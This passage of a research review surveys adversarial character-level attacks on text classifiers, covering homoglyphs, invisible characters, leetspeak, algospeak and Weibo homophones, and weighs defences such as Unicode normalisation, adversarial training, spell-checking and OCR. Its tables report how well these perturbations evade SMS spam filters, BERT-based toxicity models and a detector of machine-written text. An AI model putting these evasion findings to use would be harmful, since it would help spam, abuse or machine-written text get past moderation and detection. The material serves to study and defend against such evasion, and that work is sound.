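The most recent of these tests, published in September 2026 as *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, concerns text messages and includes apps that people install. The researchers sent spam from one phone to others running three filtering apps (Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on an iPhone) and checked which messages each app flagged. They sent every message from a newly registered SIM card so that no app could recognise the number from a blacklist.

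They also downloaded and tested 33 models that other developers had published online. Only 11 would run, and 7 of those reached an accuracy above 80%. They trained seven models of their own on about 67,000 messages from 2012 to 2024.

The visible attacks were mild. They altered only the 500 most frequent words in spam, and the character-level attacks changed at most one character per word. Links, email addresses and phone numbers stayed the same. The table shows the share of spam that six of the filters flagged.

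| Filter | Unaltered | Space inserted | Letter inserted | Similar character | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 66.2% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 68.4% | 70.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Researchers' BERT model | 99.0% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
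| Researchers' fastText model | 96.9% | 76.3% | 70.7% | 70.9% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Researchers' word-count model | 76.8% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

All three apps missed more than half of the spam that contained invisible characters or homoglyphs. Inserting a space inside a word, which takes no technical knowledge, was nearly as effective. Simple models that count words did worst, as expected from how they look words up.

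The BERT spam classifier was much more robust to inserted letters than the BERT model that Pruthi and colleagues attacked, probably because the SMS attack inserted letters at random. The spam also kept its links and phone numbers, which may have been enough for BERT to identify it. Homoglyphs were the only attack in the table that seriously reduced BERT's performance.

Invisible characters again affected some models far more than others. They cut the share of spam flagged by a published model based on RoBERTa from 99.7% to 17.6%, but the share flagged by one based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell only from 97.7% to 91.3%. A likely cause, as with IBM's classifier, is that the tokenizers treat these characters differently.

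One published BERT model flagged more spam after most of the visible changes. Inserting a letter raised the share of spam it flagged from 78.3% to 89.0%. Graham would have predicted this for a filter that had learned to treat odd spellings as a sign of spam, but it happened with only one of the seven models, and the researchers did not investigate why.

The delivery check described earlier used ten messages for each combination of hidden attack, phone and messaging standard. The reordering attack failed before transmission because the sending app corrupted the direction control while the message was being written.

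The study nevertheless reports app results for reordered messages, which are the lowest of all, between 31.7% and 36.7%. The researchers include them for comparison with earlier work but exclude reordering from their account of the real threat. They do not explain how the apps could have judged messages that phones could not send intact, so it is safest to disregard these figures.

The sample size is also in some doubt. The researchers describe using 300 spam messages for the attacks, but several of their percentages, including 17.6%, are impossible with exactly 300 messages. The drops in the table are too large for this to change the overall result, but the small differences between the three apps may mean little.

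These figures don't measure delivery rates for real spam, because the researchers used one SIM card in one country, and a spammer sending in bulk would also face the mobile operators' own filters, which check volume and routing. Some commercial services also missed most undisguised spam. In a separate test without any attack, SpamHunter caught 14.6% of spam and OOPSpam 31.3%, so a spammer would hardly need a disguise against either. Plino caught 83.4%, but it also flagged 65% of legitimate messages. All three are general text filters that were not designed for SMS.

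### How evasion grows with the number of changes

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, from October 2026, measured whether a sender gains by using more homoglyphs, which a test with one fixed amount of alteration can't show. It used the RoBERTa detector of machine-written text described earlier, which gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and classifies it as machine-written above .5.

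| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Average score | Texts that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | .981 | 0% |
| 5% | 15 | .868 | 13% |
| 10% | 30 | .682 | 32% |
| 15% | 45 | .600 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | .590 | 41% |
| 30% | 89 | .584 | 41% |

The second batch of 15 homoglyphs got more texts past the detector than the first, and changes beyond about 45 had almost no effect. The average score closely follows the share of texts that the detector still caught. At 10%, for example, it caught 68% and the average score was .682. This would happen if nearly every text scored close to either 1 or 0, in which case the homoglyphs flipped some texts completely and barely affected the others, rather than gradually weakening the detector's confidence in all of them. The texts that barely changed may have contained other features that the detector still recognised.

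This experiment used many more changes than the tests by Boucher and colleagues, who did serious damage with no more than five. Their program searched for the best place to make each change, while this experiment replaced a fixed share of the characters. The tasks and text lengths also differ, but the contrast suggests that a sender who can search for the best places needs far fewer changes than one who can't.

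Rewording worked much less well than homoglyphs. Only 5% of the texts evaded detection after a language model rewrote them three times to sound more human, and only 2% did after translation into French, then German, then back into English. Rewriting looked more promising against Graham's filter, which relied on words typical of sales pitches. The detector tested here seems to respond to how varied the vocabulary is, and rewriting made the texts more varied.

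The 41% ceiling also depends on the detector's threshold. At .5, the detector wrongly labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written, and a detector that flags so much is harder to evade. When the researchers raised the threshold to .9999, these false positives disappeared, but 97% of the homoglyph attacks succeeded and the detector caught only 1.2% of unaltered machine-written texts.

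## How people alter words in practice, and whether readers understand them

The programs in these tests altered texts to fool a classifier, and the researchers mostly assumed that people could still read the result. People who respell their own words have readers in mind and often want them to notice the spelling. Many aren't trying to get past a filter.

### Spellings taken from real comments

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes ANTHRO, a program that looks up how people have respelled a word instead of applying fixed rules. The researchers collected over 600,000 variants from 18 million texts, including tweets, search queries, and comments on Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. Some variants, such as "diiirty" and "democRATs", seem meant for emphasis or mockery.

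ANTHRO groups spellings of the same word using a modified version of Soundex, an old method of indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' version also treats lookalikes such as "@" and "a" as the same letter, and it can keep more than one opening letter. When it keeps two, "democrats" and "demokRATs" share the code DE5263, while "lesbian" and the meaningless "losbian" get different codes.

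ANTHRO then counts how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one spelling into the other. In the attacks, the researchers accepted only variants that shared a two-letter code with the original and differed from it by one such edit. This rule would have excluded "dirrrty", which is two edits from "dirty".

The attack works much like TextBugger's. It finds the words that most affect the classifier's score, then replaces each in turn with the variant that lowers the score most, until the classification changes. Le and colleagues compared it with three rule-based programs, including VIPER, which comes from *Text Processing Like Humans Do* and replaces letters with accented ones. The success rates below are averages over three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying.

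| Program | Variants of offensive words that also occur in news comments | Successful attacks on BERT | Successful attacks on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 75% | 85% |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 83% | 79% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.3% | 58% | 44% |
| VIPER | 0.1% | 7% | Nearly 100% |

ANTHRO was bound to do well in the first column, since its variants came from similar sources. The other programs' low figures are more informative because they suggest that people rarely write what these programs produce. But realism made little difference to the classifiers. VIPER's results depended almost entirely on whether the model strips accents, which this BERT does and RoBERTa doesn't. ANTHRO did better against RoBERTa partly because RoBERTa is case-sensitive, so "democRATs" and "democrats" are different inputs.

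The researchers also tested the variants on Perspective, using 200 toxic comments. They report its precision, which presumably means the share of comments it recognised as toxic, since all of them were. This fell from .95 to .90 and then .82 as they replaced between a quarter and half of each sentence at random with people's own spellings. It fell to .12 when they searched for the most damaging changes among both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's candidates. People's spellings therefore did limited harm until a program chose among them, and someone posting a comment rarely has such a program.

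Human judges preferred ANTHRO's altered texts to TextBugger's. Crowd workers and professional annotators saw an original sentence with both altered versions and chose the one that kept the meaning better. On a scale where .5 is a tie, ANTHRO scored .82 with the crowd workers and .75 with the professionals. When they chose the version a person was more likely to have written, it scored .71 and .70, respectively. Each comparison used only about 50 pairs of texts.

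The judges cited TextBugger's changes of "dumb" to "dub" and "garbage" to "garage". Each edit removes one letter and produces a different English word, and would count as mild under a perturbation budget. The judges were only choosing between two attacks, so their preference doesn't show that they understood either version.

### Algospeak

Social media users often respell or replace words they think will trigger automated moderation, a practice known as algospeak. It includes perturbations such as "s3x" and "le$bean" (for "lesbian"), and substitute words such as "unalive" and "corn" (for "porn").

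*You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) reports interviews from the summer of 2022 with 19 TikTok creators who had used altered words. Most said they were trying to keep harmless videos from disappearing. A sex educator had lost a video with a diagram of a vulva. Another creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had flagged one for harassment because it contained the written word "harassment", while videos with a disguised spelling stayed up. Others altered words in posts about race, sexuality, autism or abortion.

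These interviews show that some people have legitimate motives for using algospeak, but not how common those motives are. The researchers looked for people who used algospeak and excluded videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, so they were unlikely to find harmful uses. Sixteen of the 19 creators were white, and 15 lived in the United States.

News organisations also alter words. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team puts symbols, digits and asterisks into sensitive words. It avoids substitutes like "corn" because they can be specific to one language, culture or group, and Deutsche Welle, which works in 32 languages, can't assume viewers know them.

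Some TikTok creators told Steen and colleagues that the platform easily recognised "s3x", so people switched to "seggs", and that new words such as "unalive" worked better than adding punctuation to the old one. They also thought that the filter eventually learned popular substitutes. If they are right, the spellings that outsiders find easiest to read are also the easiest for the filter to detect, and writers who keep changing their spellings to evade it lose some of their audience.

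One creator called algospeak 90% effective, but no one compared the same video with and without it. A video that stayed up with "seggs" in its caption might also have stayed up with "sex". In a companion paper, Klug, Steen and Yurechko report that algospeak helped creators avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good content.

### Filters that may not exist

Creators mostly infer the rules from what happens to their own and other people's videos. But a video with few views may have been suppressed by a filter or may just have been unpopular. One of the 19 creators posted openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the word. Another believed that TikTok kept an unpublished list of forbidden words. According to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), there are no public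 statistics on TikTok's moderation that could settle such questions. The researchers interviewed in the article found that users of all backgrounds censored their own language, but that those who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups.

Some of the filters are real. When Steen and colleagues searched TikTok for 70 algospeak terms, three of them ("ouid", for "weed", and two that sound like "suicide") produced no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline. TikTok had evidently connected these spellings with drugs and suicide, at least in its search function, but the searches don't show how it treated videos containing them.

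In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) measured the habit on a much larger scale, in the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao counted only replacements of Chinese characters with Latin letters, such as 麻y for 麻药 ("narcotic"), where "y" is the first letter of the second character's pronunciation. A language model proposed altered words, and Zhao checked them by hand to make a dictionary of 2,067 terms.

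About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses that were altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Superlatives and words like "first" | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.1% |

The superlatives are the oddest entry, because Chinese law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" in advertisements, and a film summary is not an advertisement. Platforms enforce the ban on merchants, but Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, has said that the platform restricts such wording only in e-commerce. He also said it was a rumour that users must write 米 ("rice") instead of the word for money.

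Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation drive algospeak more than the moderation itself. The low rates of alteration fit this view, since even words for killing appeared in plain form about 94% of the time. But the sample comes from YouTube and includes only videos that stayed up, so it can't show how often Douyin removed the plain word. Liang also speaks for the company whose moderation is in dispute.

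Creators don't seem to agree about which words are dangerous. Zhao ran a sample of the captions, restored to normal spelling, through two commercial tools that warn creators about risky words. The tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, along with thousands that creators had mostly left unaltered. Zhao had expected creators to be more careful in videos with paid promotions, where they had more to lose. The overall alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in those videos, although creators altered superlatives more often. Only 498 videos had paid promotions.

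The dictionary contains hardly any disguised political names or LGBTQ terms. Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects entirely because the penalties are too severe. If so, altered spelling is most common where people consider the risk moderate.

### Homophones on Weibo

On Chinese social media, people used homophones such as "river crab" against censorship long before anyone called it algospeak. Sina Weibo, a microblogging service similar to Twitter, used both keyword matching and large numbers of human censors. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) tested whether a program could substitute homophones automatically and whether readers would still understand the posts.

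The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and identified the words most likely to have triggered the censorship. For each word, their program listed characters with the same sounds, ignoring tone, and combined them into possible replacements. It then picked at random from the 20 replacements with the most familiar characters. The researchers made the choice random to keep Weibo from just adding one popular homophone to its list. The program shortened words of four or more characters to two or three, and many of the results had no meaning of their own.

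They posted the original and altered versions from 12 new accounts, then checked every minute for 48 hours to see which were still visible.

| Outcome | Original posts | Posts with homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Weibo removed the single post | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

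Among the posts that Weibo removed individually, the altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. This difference is the basis for the paper's claim that homophones made posts last three times as long. But the comparison leaves out posts that disappeared along with an account, which account for 195 of the 226 originals that disappeared, so it doesn't establish that altered posts lasted longer overall. Of the posts that were visible, 41% of each version disappeared within 48 hours.

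Homophones may have helped a few more posts to appear at all, but this is uncertain because the paper gives both 32 and 46 as the number of altered posts that never became visible. If 46 is correct, the difference from the 56 original posts that never became visible could easily be chance.

More than half of the original posts also survived, although Weibo had previously censored all of them. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that censors cared less about accounts without followers and about old news. Censors were more likely to remove posts about more recent events, whether original or altered. Evading censorship in this test was therefore easier than it would be for a popular account posting about recent events.

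### What readers can recover

In the Weibo study, 22 Chinese-speaking crowd workers also read the altered posts, providing 1,824 readings, three for each post. They were told that homophones had replaced some words, and were asked to find these words, guess the originals and say whether they had trouble understanding the post.

| Result | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| Reader reported no difficulty | 97% |
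| Reader found every replaced word | 34% |
| Reader guessed at least half of the original words | 60% |
| Reader guessed every original word | 30% |

The paper's main finding, that most readers understood 99% of the posts, relies on the first row. This is weak evidence by itself, because people who miss the point of a post may not realise it. The guesses are a better test, and they suggest that many readers understood the general subject without working out the exact words. Even the guesses were scored leniently, since one counted if it matched only part of the right word.

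Recognizing the general subject may be enough for a protest or a joke, but not for a post whose point is the name of a person or place. Two of the three posts that confused most of their readers were about news from 2013, and homophones had replaced all the important words, so readers had neither those words nor a current event to guess from. The number of replaced words made no significant difference across the whole sample, so understanding may depend on whether the remaining words and the reader's own knowledge are enough to identify the subject.

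The warning about homophones made the workers' task easier than ordinary reading, but they lacked a real follower's knowledge of the author and the day's news, which made it harder. People who invent their own homophones can also choose ones their readers will recognise, which this program couldn't do.

Leetspeak is much easier to read. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, measured how quickly people recognise a word just after a glimpse of its leetspeak version. Participants saw a row of hash signs for half a second, then a string such as "M4T3R14L" for 50 milliseconds, then the target "MATERIAL", and decided whether the target was a real word. They were substantially faster after a leetspeak version than after a string whose substituted characters did not resemble the original letters. The glimpse was too short for deliberate decoding, so the visual system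 seems to process a 4 as an "A" more or less automatically.

This supports the assumption that a word stays readable when digits replace a few of its letters. However, the experiment measured how fast people recognised single words, and the plain word always followed the altered one. Someone who reads "M4T3R14L" in a comment doesn't then see the plain word. The result also doesn't extend to arbitrary symbols, because the digits have to resemble the letters they replace.

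Swapped letters are harder to assess because a reader can understand a swap and still think it looks wrong. Readers have little trouble with "langauge", and experiments with swapped letters led psychologists to give up the idea that readers assign each letter a rigid position. But the judges in the ANTHRO study thought "stuupid" looked more like a real typo than "sutpid".

These results support the assumption that readers can understand one or two lightly altered words in an otherwise normal sentence, but they don't support it for texts in which a program has altered every important word. A test may count such a text as a successful evasion when few people would bother to read it.

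### What an altered spelling tells a filter

"V1agra" was strong evidence of spam in Graham's mail because hardly any honest correspondent wrote it. As an invented example, suppose "seggs" appears in 5% of the rule-breaking posts about sex on a video platform and 4% of the permitted ones. Seeing it would then multiply the odds of a violation by only 1.25. Nobody has published the real percentages, but the interviews give good reason to think that harmless users write "seggs" far more often than honest correspondents wrote "V1agra".

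An altered spelling suggests that the writer may be trying to avoid a filter, but it doesn't prove that the content is harmful. People also alter words to mock, as in "DemocRATs", or for emphasis, as in "sooo". A film summary on YouTube may contain a disguised word only because its creator was worried about moderation on Douyin.

A filter that restores normal spelling can still flag harmless posts. If it changes a disguised "harassment" back to the plain word and then flags every post that contains it, an educator who disguised the word to keep her videos up will lose them again.

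## Trials of defences

A defence can cause errors of its own, so a trial has to measure both how much altered spam or abuse the defended filter catches and how often it misclassifies ordinary text. Most published trials test the altered text much more thoroughly.

### Normalisation step by step

An operator can add normalisation to an existing filter without retraining it. For example, someone might write "flat" with an invisible zero-width space after the "f", the digit 1 for the "l", a Cyrillic "а", and a "t" from Unicode's bold mathematical letters. Undoing these changes takes four steps.

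| Step | Characters after the step |
|---|---|
| None | f, zero-width space, 1, Cyrillic а, bold 𝐭 |
| Remove invisible characters | f, 1, Cyrillic а, bold 𝐭 |
| Apply Unicode compatibility normalisation | f, 1, Cyrillic а, t |
| Replace lookalike letters | f, 1, a, t |
| Replace digits with letters | "flat" or "fiat" |

Boucher and colleagues say that for many applications, removing a standard set of invisible characters would block the attacks that rely on them. But some text, such as Persian words and the Scottish flag emoji, needs these characters. If an operator can't remove them, the researchers recommend adding them to the model's vocabulary so that they don't produce the unknown token.

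A filter has to apply direction and deletion controls rather than just remove them. If a message stores "4321" but a direction control makes it display as "1234", removing the control leaves "4321", so the filter has to use Unicode's display rules to put the characters in the order readers see. Removing a deletion control would leave the overwritten text in the message. Boucher and colleagues suspect that deletion controls have few legitimate uses, so a filter could instead issue a warning when it finds one.

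For the second step, the Unicode Consortium defines four normalisation forms. NFC and NFD merge different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one code point or as "e" followed by an accent. The compatibility forms, NFKC and NFKD, also merge variants such as bold mathematical letters and the joined "ﬁ" with ordinary letters. They lose some meaning, since "2⁵" becomes "25".

None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. Dürst's conference tutorial *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization* (2020) lists "accidental graphical similarities" separately from compatibility equivalence.

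The Unicode Consortium's table of confusable characters maps about 6,565 characters to characters that look like them, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Software uses the table to convert each string to a "skeleton", and two strings with the same skeleton look alike. The skeleton of "paypal" stays the same when Cyrillic lookalikes replace some of its Latin letters.

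The table is a poor tool for cleaning text, however. It maps "m" to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, "rnodern", which a classifier trained on ordinary English would not recognise. As paultendo points out, the standard says that skeletons should not be used to normalise identifiers, such as usernames. A filter can safely use them to detect that a word looks like "paypal" without being "paypal". But an operator shouldn't store skeletons permanently, because a widely used software library warns that they may change between releases, as paultendo notes in *confusable detection without nfkc*.

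The order of the steps also matters. Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) turns the old long "ſ" into "s", while the confusables table turns it into "f". "ſend" therefore becomes "send" if NFKC is applied first and "fend" if the table is.

The last step in the example is ambiguous because "flat" and "fiat" are both English words. The filter can't choose between them with a dictionary alone and needs the rest of the sentence. The full confusables table maps 1 to "l", so it would always produce "flat". A rule that converts every digit would also change "room 101" to "room lol". Restricting the rule to words that mix letters and digits protects the room number but still damages "MP3" and "B12".

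Replacing lookalike letters is even riskier in multilingual text. The Russian word "сор", meaning "litter", is written in Cyrillic but looks like the English word "cop". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023) distinguishes mixed-script confusables from whole-script confusables. A filter that converted only words that mix scripts would leave "сор" alone but miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. Boucher and colleagues' project page, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, warns that a defence suitable for English may not suit a multilingual search engine.

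An operator can score both the original and the normalised text and act on the higher score, so that normalising doesn't discard the evidence in an odd spelling. This catches everything that either version would catch alone, but it also keeps the false positives of both.

### Matching altered words against a list

In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested a more targeted kind of normalisation. Their program searched each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms, allowing for lookalike symbols, inserted punctuation or spaces, and repeated letters. It replaced each match with the plain term, then sent the comment to Perspective.

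The trial used 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website, with 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of alteration. Perspective alone gave an average score below .5 to 18 of the comments at the lighter level and 22 at the heavier level. When the program processed the comments first, the average scores were within .03 of the original comments' scores for 21 comments at the lighter level and 20 at the heavier level. The largest gaps were .15 and .26, respectively.

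These are large gains, but the test favoured the defence. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the list by running every word of the 24 comments through Perspective and keeping those that scored above 50%. The program therefore had the terms it needed to find, and the trial doesn't show how well it would detect an insult missing from the list. They also left swapped letters, and letters built from several symbols, to future work.

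The trial also does not show how often the program would find a listed term by mistake. Matching across spaces and punctuation can cause the kind of error that early filters made with Penistone, but the only harmless comments in the trial were negated versions of the 24 toxic ones. The researchers processed these with a second program that deleted listed phrases such as "not idiots". Removing that phrase from one comment cut its score from 86% to 25%, and the scores of most other negated comments fell below 50%. The second program therefore reduced false positives caused by negation, but it left sentences unfinished.

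Processing time nearly doubled. Part of this may be specific to the experiment, which sent each comment to two separate online services.

### Spell-checking and adversarial training

A spell checker replaces an unfamiliar word with a similar one from a general dictionary, so it doesn't need a list of insults. Adversarial training leaves the incoming text as it is and adds altered examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Gröndahl and colleagues tried both on their hate-speech models. For adversarial training, they ran each attack program on the training texts, both hateful and harmless, and added the results, which doubled the training set.

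Each cell below shows a model's F1 under attack, first without the defence and then with it.

| Attack and defence | Characters, regression | Words, network A, racist or sexist tweets | Words, network A, tweets about refugees and Muslims | Words, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack or defence | .75 | .76 | .69 | .50 |
| Typos, spell checker | .60 → .68 | .27 → .68 | .23 → .43 | .30 → .37 |
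| Typos, adversarial training | .60 → .71 | .27 → .67 | .23 → .61 | .30 → .42 |
| Leetspeak, adversarial training | .61 → .74 | .09 → .77 | .03 → .76 | .04 → .48 |
| Spaces added, adversarial training | .75 → .71 | .43 → .66 | .08 → .63 | .18 → .44 |
| Spaces removed, adversarial training | .54 → .75 | .00 → .00 | .00 → .00 | .01 → .02 |
| Non-hateful words appended, adversarial training | .47 → .67 | .50 → .74 | .14 → .64 | .45 → .30 |

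Adversarial training worked best against leetspeak because the attack program always made the same replacements. For each hateful word in the original training data, adversarial training added the exact leetspeak spelling used in the test. A sender who chose a different digit for one letter would produce a spelling that was not in the word models' training data. Gröndahl and colleagues note that a simple program could also undo their leetspeak by turning the digits back into letters.

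The typo program swapped letters at random, so the training data covered only some of the possible misspellings, and the gains were smaller. Training on comments without spaces did not help the word models because it added each comment to the vocabulary as one long word, which is useful only if someone posts exactly the same comment again. The character models recovered fully because removing spaces leaves most short runs of characters intact.

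In the last row, adversarial training made the word regression model worse. Gröndahl and colleagues blame its training data, in which most of the non-hateful tweets were offensive.

The spell checker restored network A's score from .27 to .68 on racist or sexist tweets, although the typo program was supposed to produce misspellings that a spell checker wouldn't fix. It helped much less when the same network was trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, probably because that model's vocabulary was so small that it lacked many of the corrected words too. A spell checker also can't help when the altered word is a real one, such as "garage" for "garbage", and it may wrongly change surnames, slang and foreign words.

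F1 takes false positives into account, but the program had altered every hateful text in these tests. The defended scores therefore don't measure how much the spell checker or the extra training would reduce performance when nobody is attacking.

### Characters and context

With a character model, another defence against changes in spacing is to delete every space from both the training data and the incoming text, so that adding or removing spaces makes no difference. Gröndahl and colleagues found that this lowered the F1 scores of their two character models by at most .03. It doesn't help against appended words. For those, the researchers suggest reconsidering older keyword methods, since harmless words can't cancel a keyword. But these methods would add false positives, because they also flag innocent uses of a keyword.

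To defend against lookalike characters, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* represented each character by its appearance, so that "a" and an accented "á" start out as similar inputs instead of unrelated ones. Visual representations, adversarial training and rule-based recovery all made models substantially more robust, but with each defence the models still performed worse on altered text than on unaltered text.

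*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) describes a denoising autoencoder that reads each word letter by letter, then uses the surrounding words to work out the original. Context matters for words such as "duck", which can be a bird or a disguised swear word and which a spell checker would not flag. The researchers altered 70% of the words in web text and online comments and trained the model to predict the originals. A toxicity classifier then used the model's internal representation of each word.

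This model must be trained on the kinds of change a sender might make, but not on the particular words the sender will disguise. Adversarial training needs both, which Kurita and colleagues consider a major limitation because a sender can easily switch to other words.

The researchers tested the defences on Wikipedia comments with altered toxic words and repeated harmless phrases. Ten people had rated a sample of such comments, and the alterations made no significant difference to how toxic the comments seemed. The table gives the researchers' reported recall, and precision calculated from their recall and F1.

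| Model | Training | Recall under attack | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | .60 | .59 |
| BERT | Adversarial | .77 | .51 |
| Denoising model | Ordinary | .60 | .60 |
| Denoising model | Adversarial | .73 | .51 |
| Average of both | Ordinary | .73 | .50 |
| Average of both | Adversarial | .80 | .52 |

BERT's recall without an attack was .91, and no defence fully restored it. The denoising model did slightly better than BERT when the attack only altered words, with a recall of .64 against .61, but worse when it only added harmless phrases, with .81 against .88. The average of the two models had the highest recall because they made different mistakes.

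The precision column shows that adversarial training made BERT's flags less often correct. For every 1,000 toxic comments in the attacked test, the training helped BERT find about 160 more but also made it wrongly flag about 300 more harmless ones. On unaltered comments, BERT found about 10 fewer toxic comments per 1,000 after the training and wrongly flagged about 110 more harmless ones. Kurita and colleagues set each model's threshold to give the best F1 on its training data. An operator could choose a stricter threshold to reduce false flags, but would lose some of the recall.

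### Training on one attack and facing another

Kurita and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kinds of alteration. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, the 2026 study, criticises earlier work on SMS spam for doing the same. Its filters were trained on some attacks, with others held back for the test.

The protection carried over almost completely to held-out attacks of the same family. For example, a filter trained on one kind of visible character change also resisted others. The protection was much weaker against attacks that work differently, especially homoglyphs. This is to be expected, since examples with an extra letter teach a model nothing about Cyrillic code points.

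The study combined several models that split text into tokens in different ways, including one with adversarial training, because earlier research had found that the choice of tokens influences whether a message that fools one model also fools another more than any other design feature does. The researchers compared three ways of voting. Minority voting, in which a message can count as spam even if most of the models accept it, worked best against attacks. Majority voting, which is more common, proved fragile.

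How much such a combination helps depends on whether its members miss the same messages. In the study's earlier tests, homoglyphs reduced the share of spam flagged by three of the undefended models to 41.3%, 33.4% and 13.3%. If the models' misses were independent, 66% of the spam would be flagged by at least one of them. If the two weaker models caught only spam that the strongest also caught, the figure would be 41.3%.

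False positives add up in the same way. If three filters each flag 1% of legitimate messages and their mistakes are independent, a rule that flags a message when any one filter does will flag almost 3% of them. The researchers acknowledge that the combinations that catch the most spam also have more false positives. They recommend more cautious settings for one-time passwords and bank messages than for traffic that is mostly marketing.

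### Reading the text from a picture

A filter can also work from the displayed text instead of the stored text, by rendering the message as an image and applying optical character recognition (OCR). Microsoft's email filter can do this, and Boucher and colleagues tested the idea on an English-to-French translation system.

One trial used optical character recognition (OCR) to protect a translation system from hidden attacks. It reused 500 altered sentences for each kind of attack. A program applied any control characters, rendered each sentence as an image in a single font, and read the image with Tesseract, a free OCR program tuned to that font. The translation system then received Tesseract's output. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs.

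The defence lowered the system's BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread normal text. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one made by a person. Tesseract made more mistakes with homoglyphs, so the protection weakened as their number grew. Boucher and colleagues expect a better OCR program to reduce the loss in score, but they note that the extra computing may be too much for some applications.

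A loss of 6.2% in translation quality can't be converted into a number of wrongly flagged comments. A misread letter in an unimportant word may have no effect on a toxicity classifier's output, while one that turns a harmless word into an insult may change it greatly. The method also doesn't counter visible changes, because even error-free reading leaves "p4ypal" as it is.

### Attackers who know the defence

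Boucher and colleagues had made their altered sentences to fool the translation system when it had no OCR step. An attacker who knew about that step would try something else, such as homoglyphs that Tesseract misreads. The trial shows that the defence stops existing attacks, but a sender who notices that messages are being blocked will probably change them. An adaptive test allows for this by letting the attacker search for weaknesses in the whole defended system.

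Some protection survives such a search by design. Let *N*(*x*) be the normalised form of a text *x*, and suppose the filter scores only that form. If two texts satisfy

*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*′)

the filter must give them the same score. A filter that removes zero-width spaces will therefore treat a word the same way however many of them the sender inserts, and knowing about the defence doesn't help. The sender has to find a change that normalisation does not undo, such as an invisible character missing from the operator's list.

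Spell checkers, word lists and trained models offer no comparable guarantee, because their protection depends on which change the sender picks. For instance, a sender can get around a rule that always turns 1 into "l" by using 1 for "i". The relevant measure is therefore the worst-case one used by Pruthi and colleagues, which counts a text as protected only if the filter classifies it correctly under every permitted change.

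Gröndahl and colleagues aimed for typos that a spell checker wouldn't fix, but their program picked the letters to swap at random and didn't search for swaps that would beat the defended model. The attack programs in the trials by Kurita, Rodriguez and their colleagues didn't take the defence into account at all, so none of these trials measures the worst case. The held-out attacks in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* come closer because they are new to the filter, but they are still weaker than attacks designed to beat it. The reported gains are therefore best read as upper limits on what a defence would achieve against a persistent sender.

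*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) showed that tiny changes to an image of text can make an OCR system produce different words, and that these errors can drastically change the results of any language software that uses its output. Such changes directly threaten filters that read text from uploaded images. The threat is smaller when the filter itself turns the text into an image, because the sender then controls the characters but not the individual pixels.

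An OCR model can also introduce invisible characters. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes an attack in which someone tampers with the model so that certain patches in an image cause it to add these characters to its output. An operator who uses another developer's OCR model should therefore remove invisible characters from its output, even though an image can't contain any.

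## How large language models read altered text

Spell checkers, adversarial training and OCR all compensate for a filter that can't connect an altered word with the original. A large language model may be able to make that connection unaided. The history of older filters gives some reason to doubt it, in an argument with four premises:

1. Filters process encoded text, while people read shapes and use context.
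2. Senders can produce readable variants of a word cheaply and in huge numbers.
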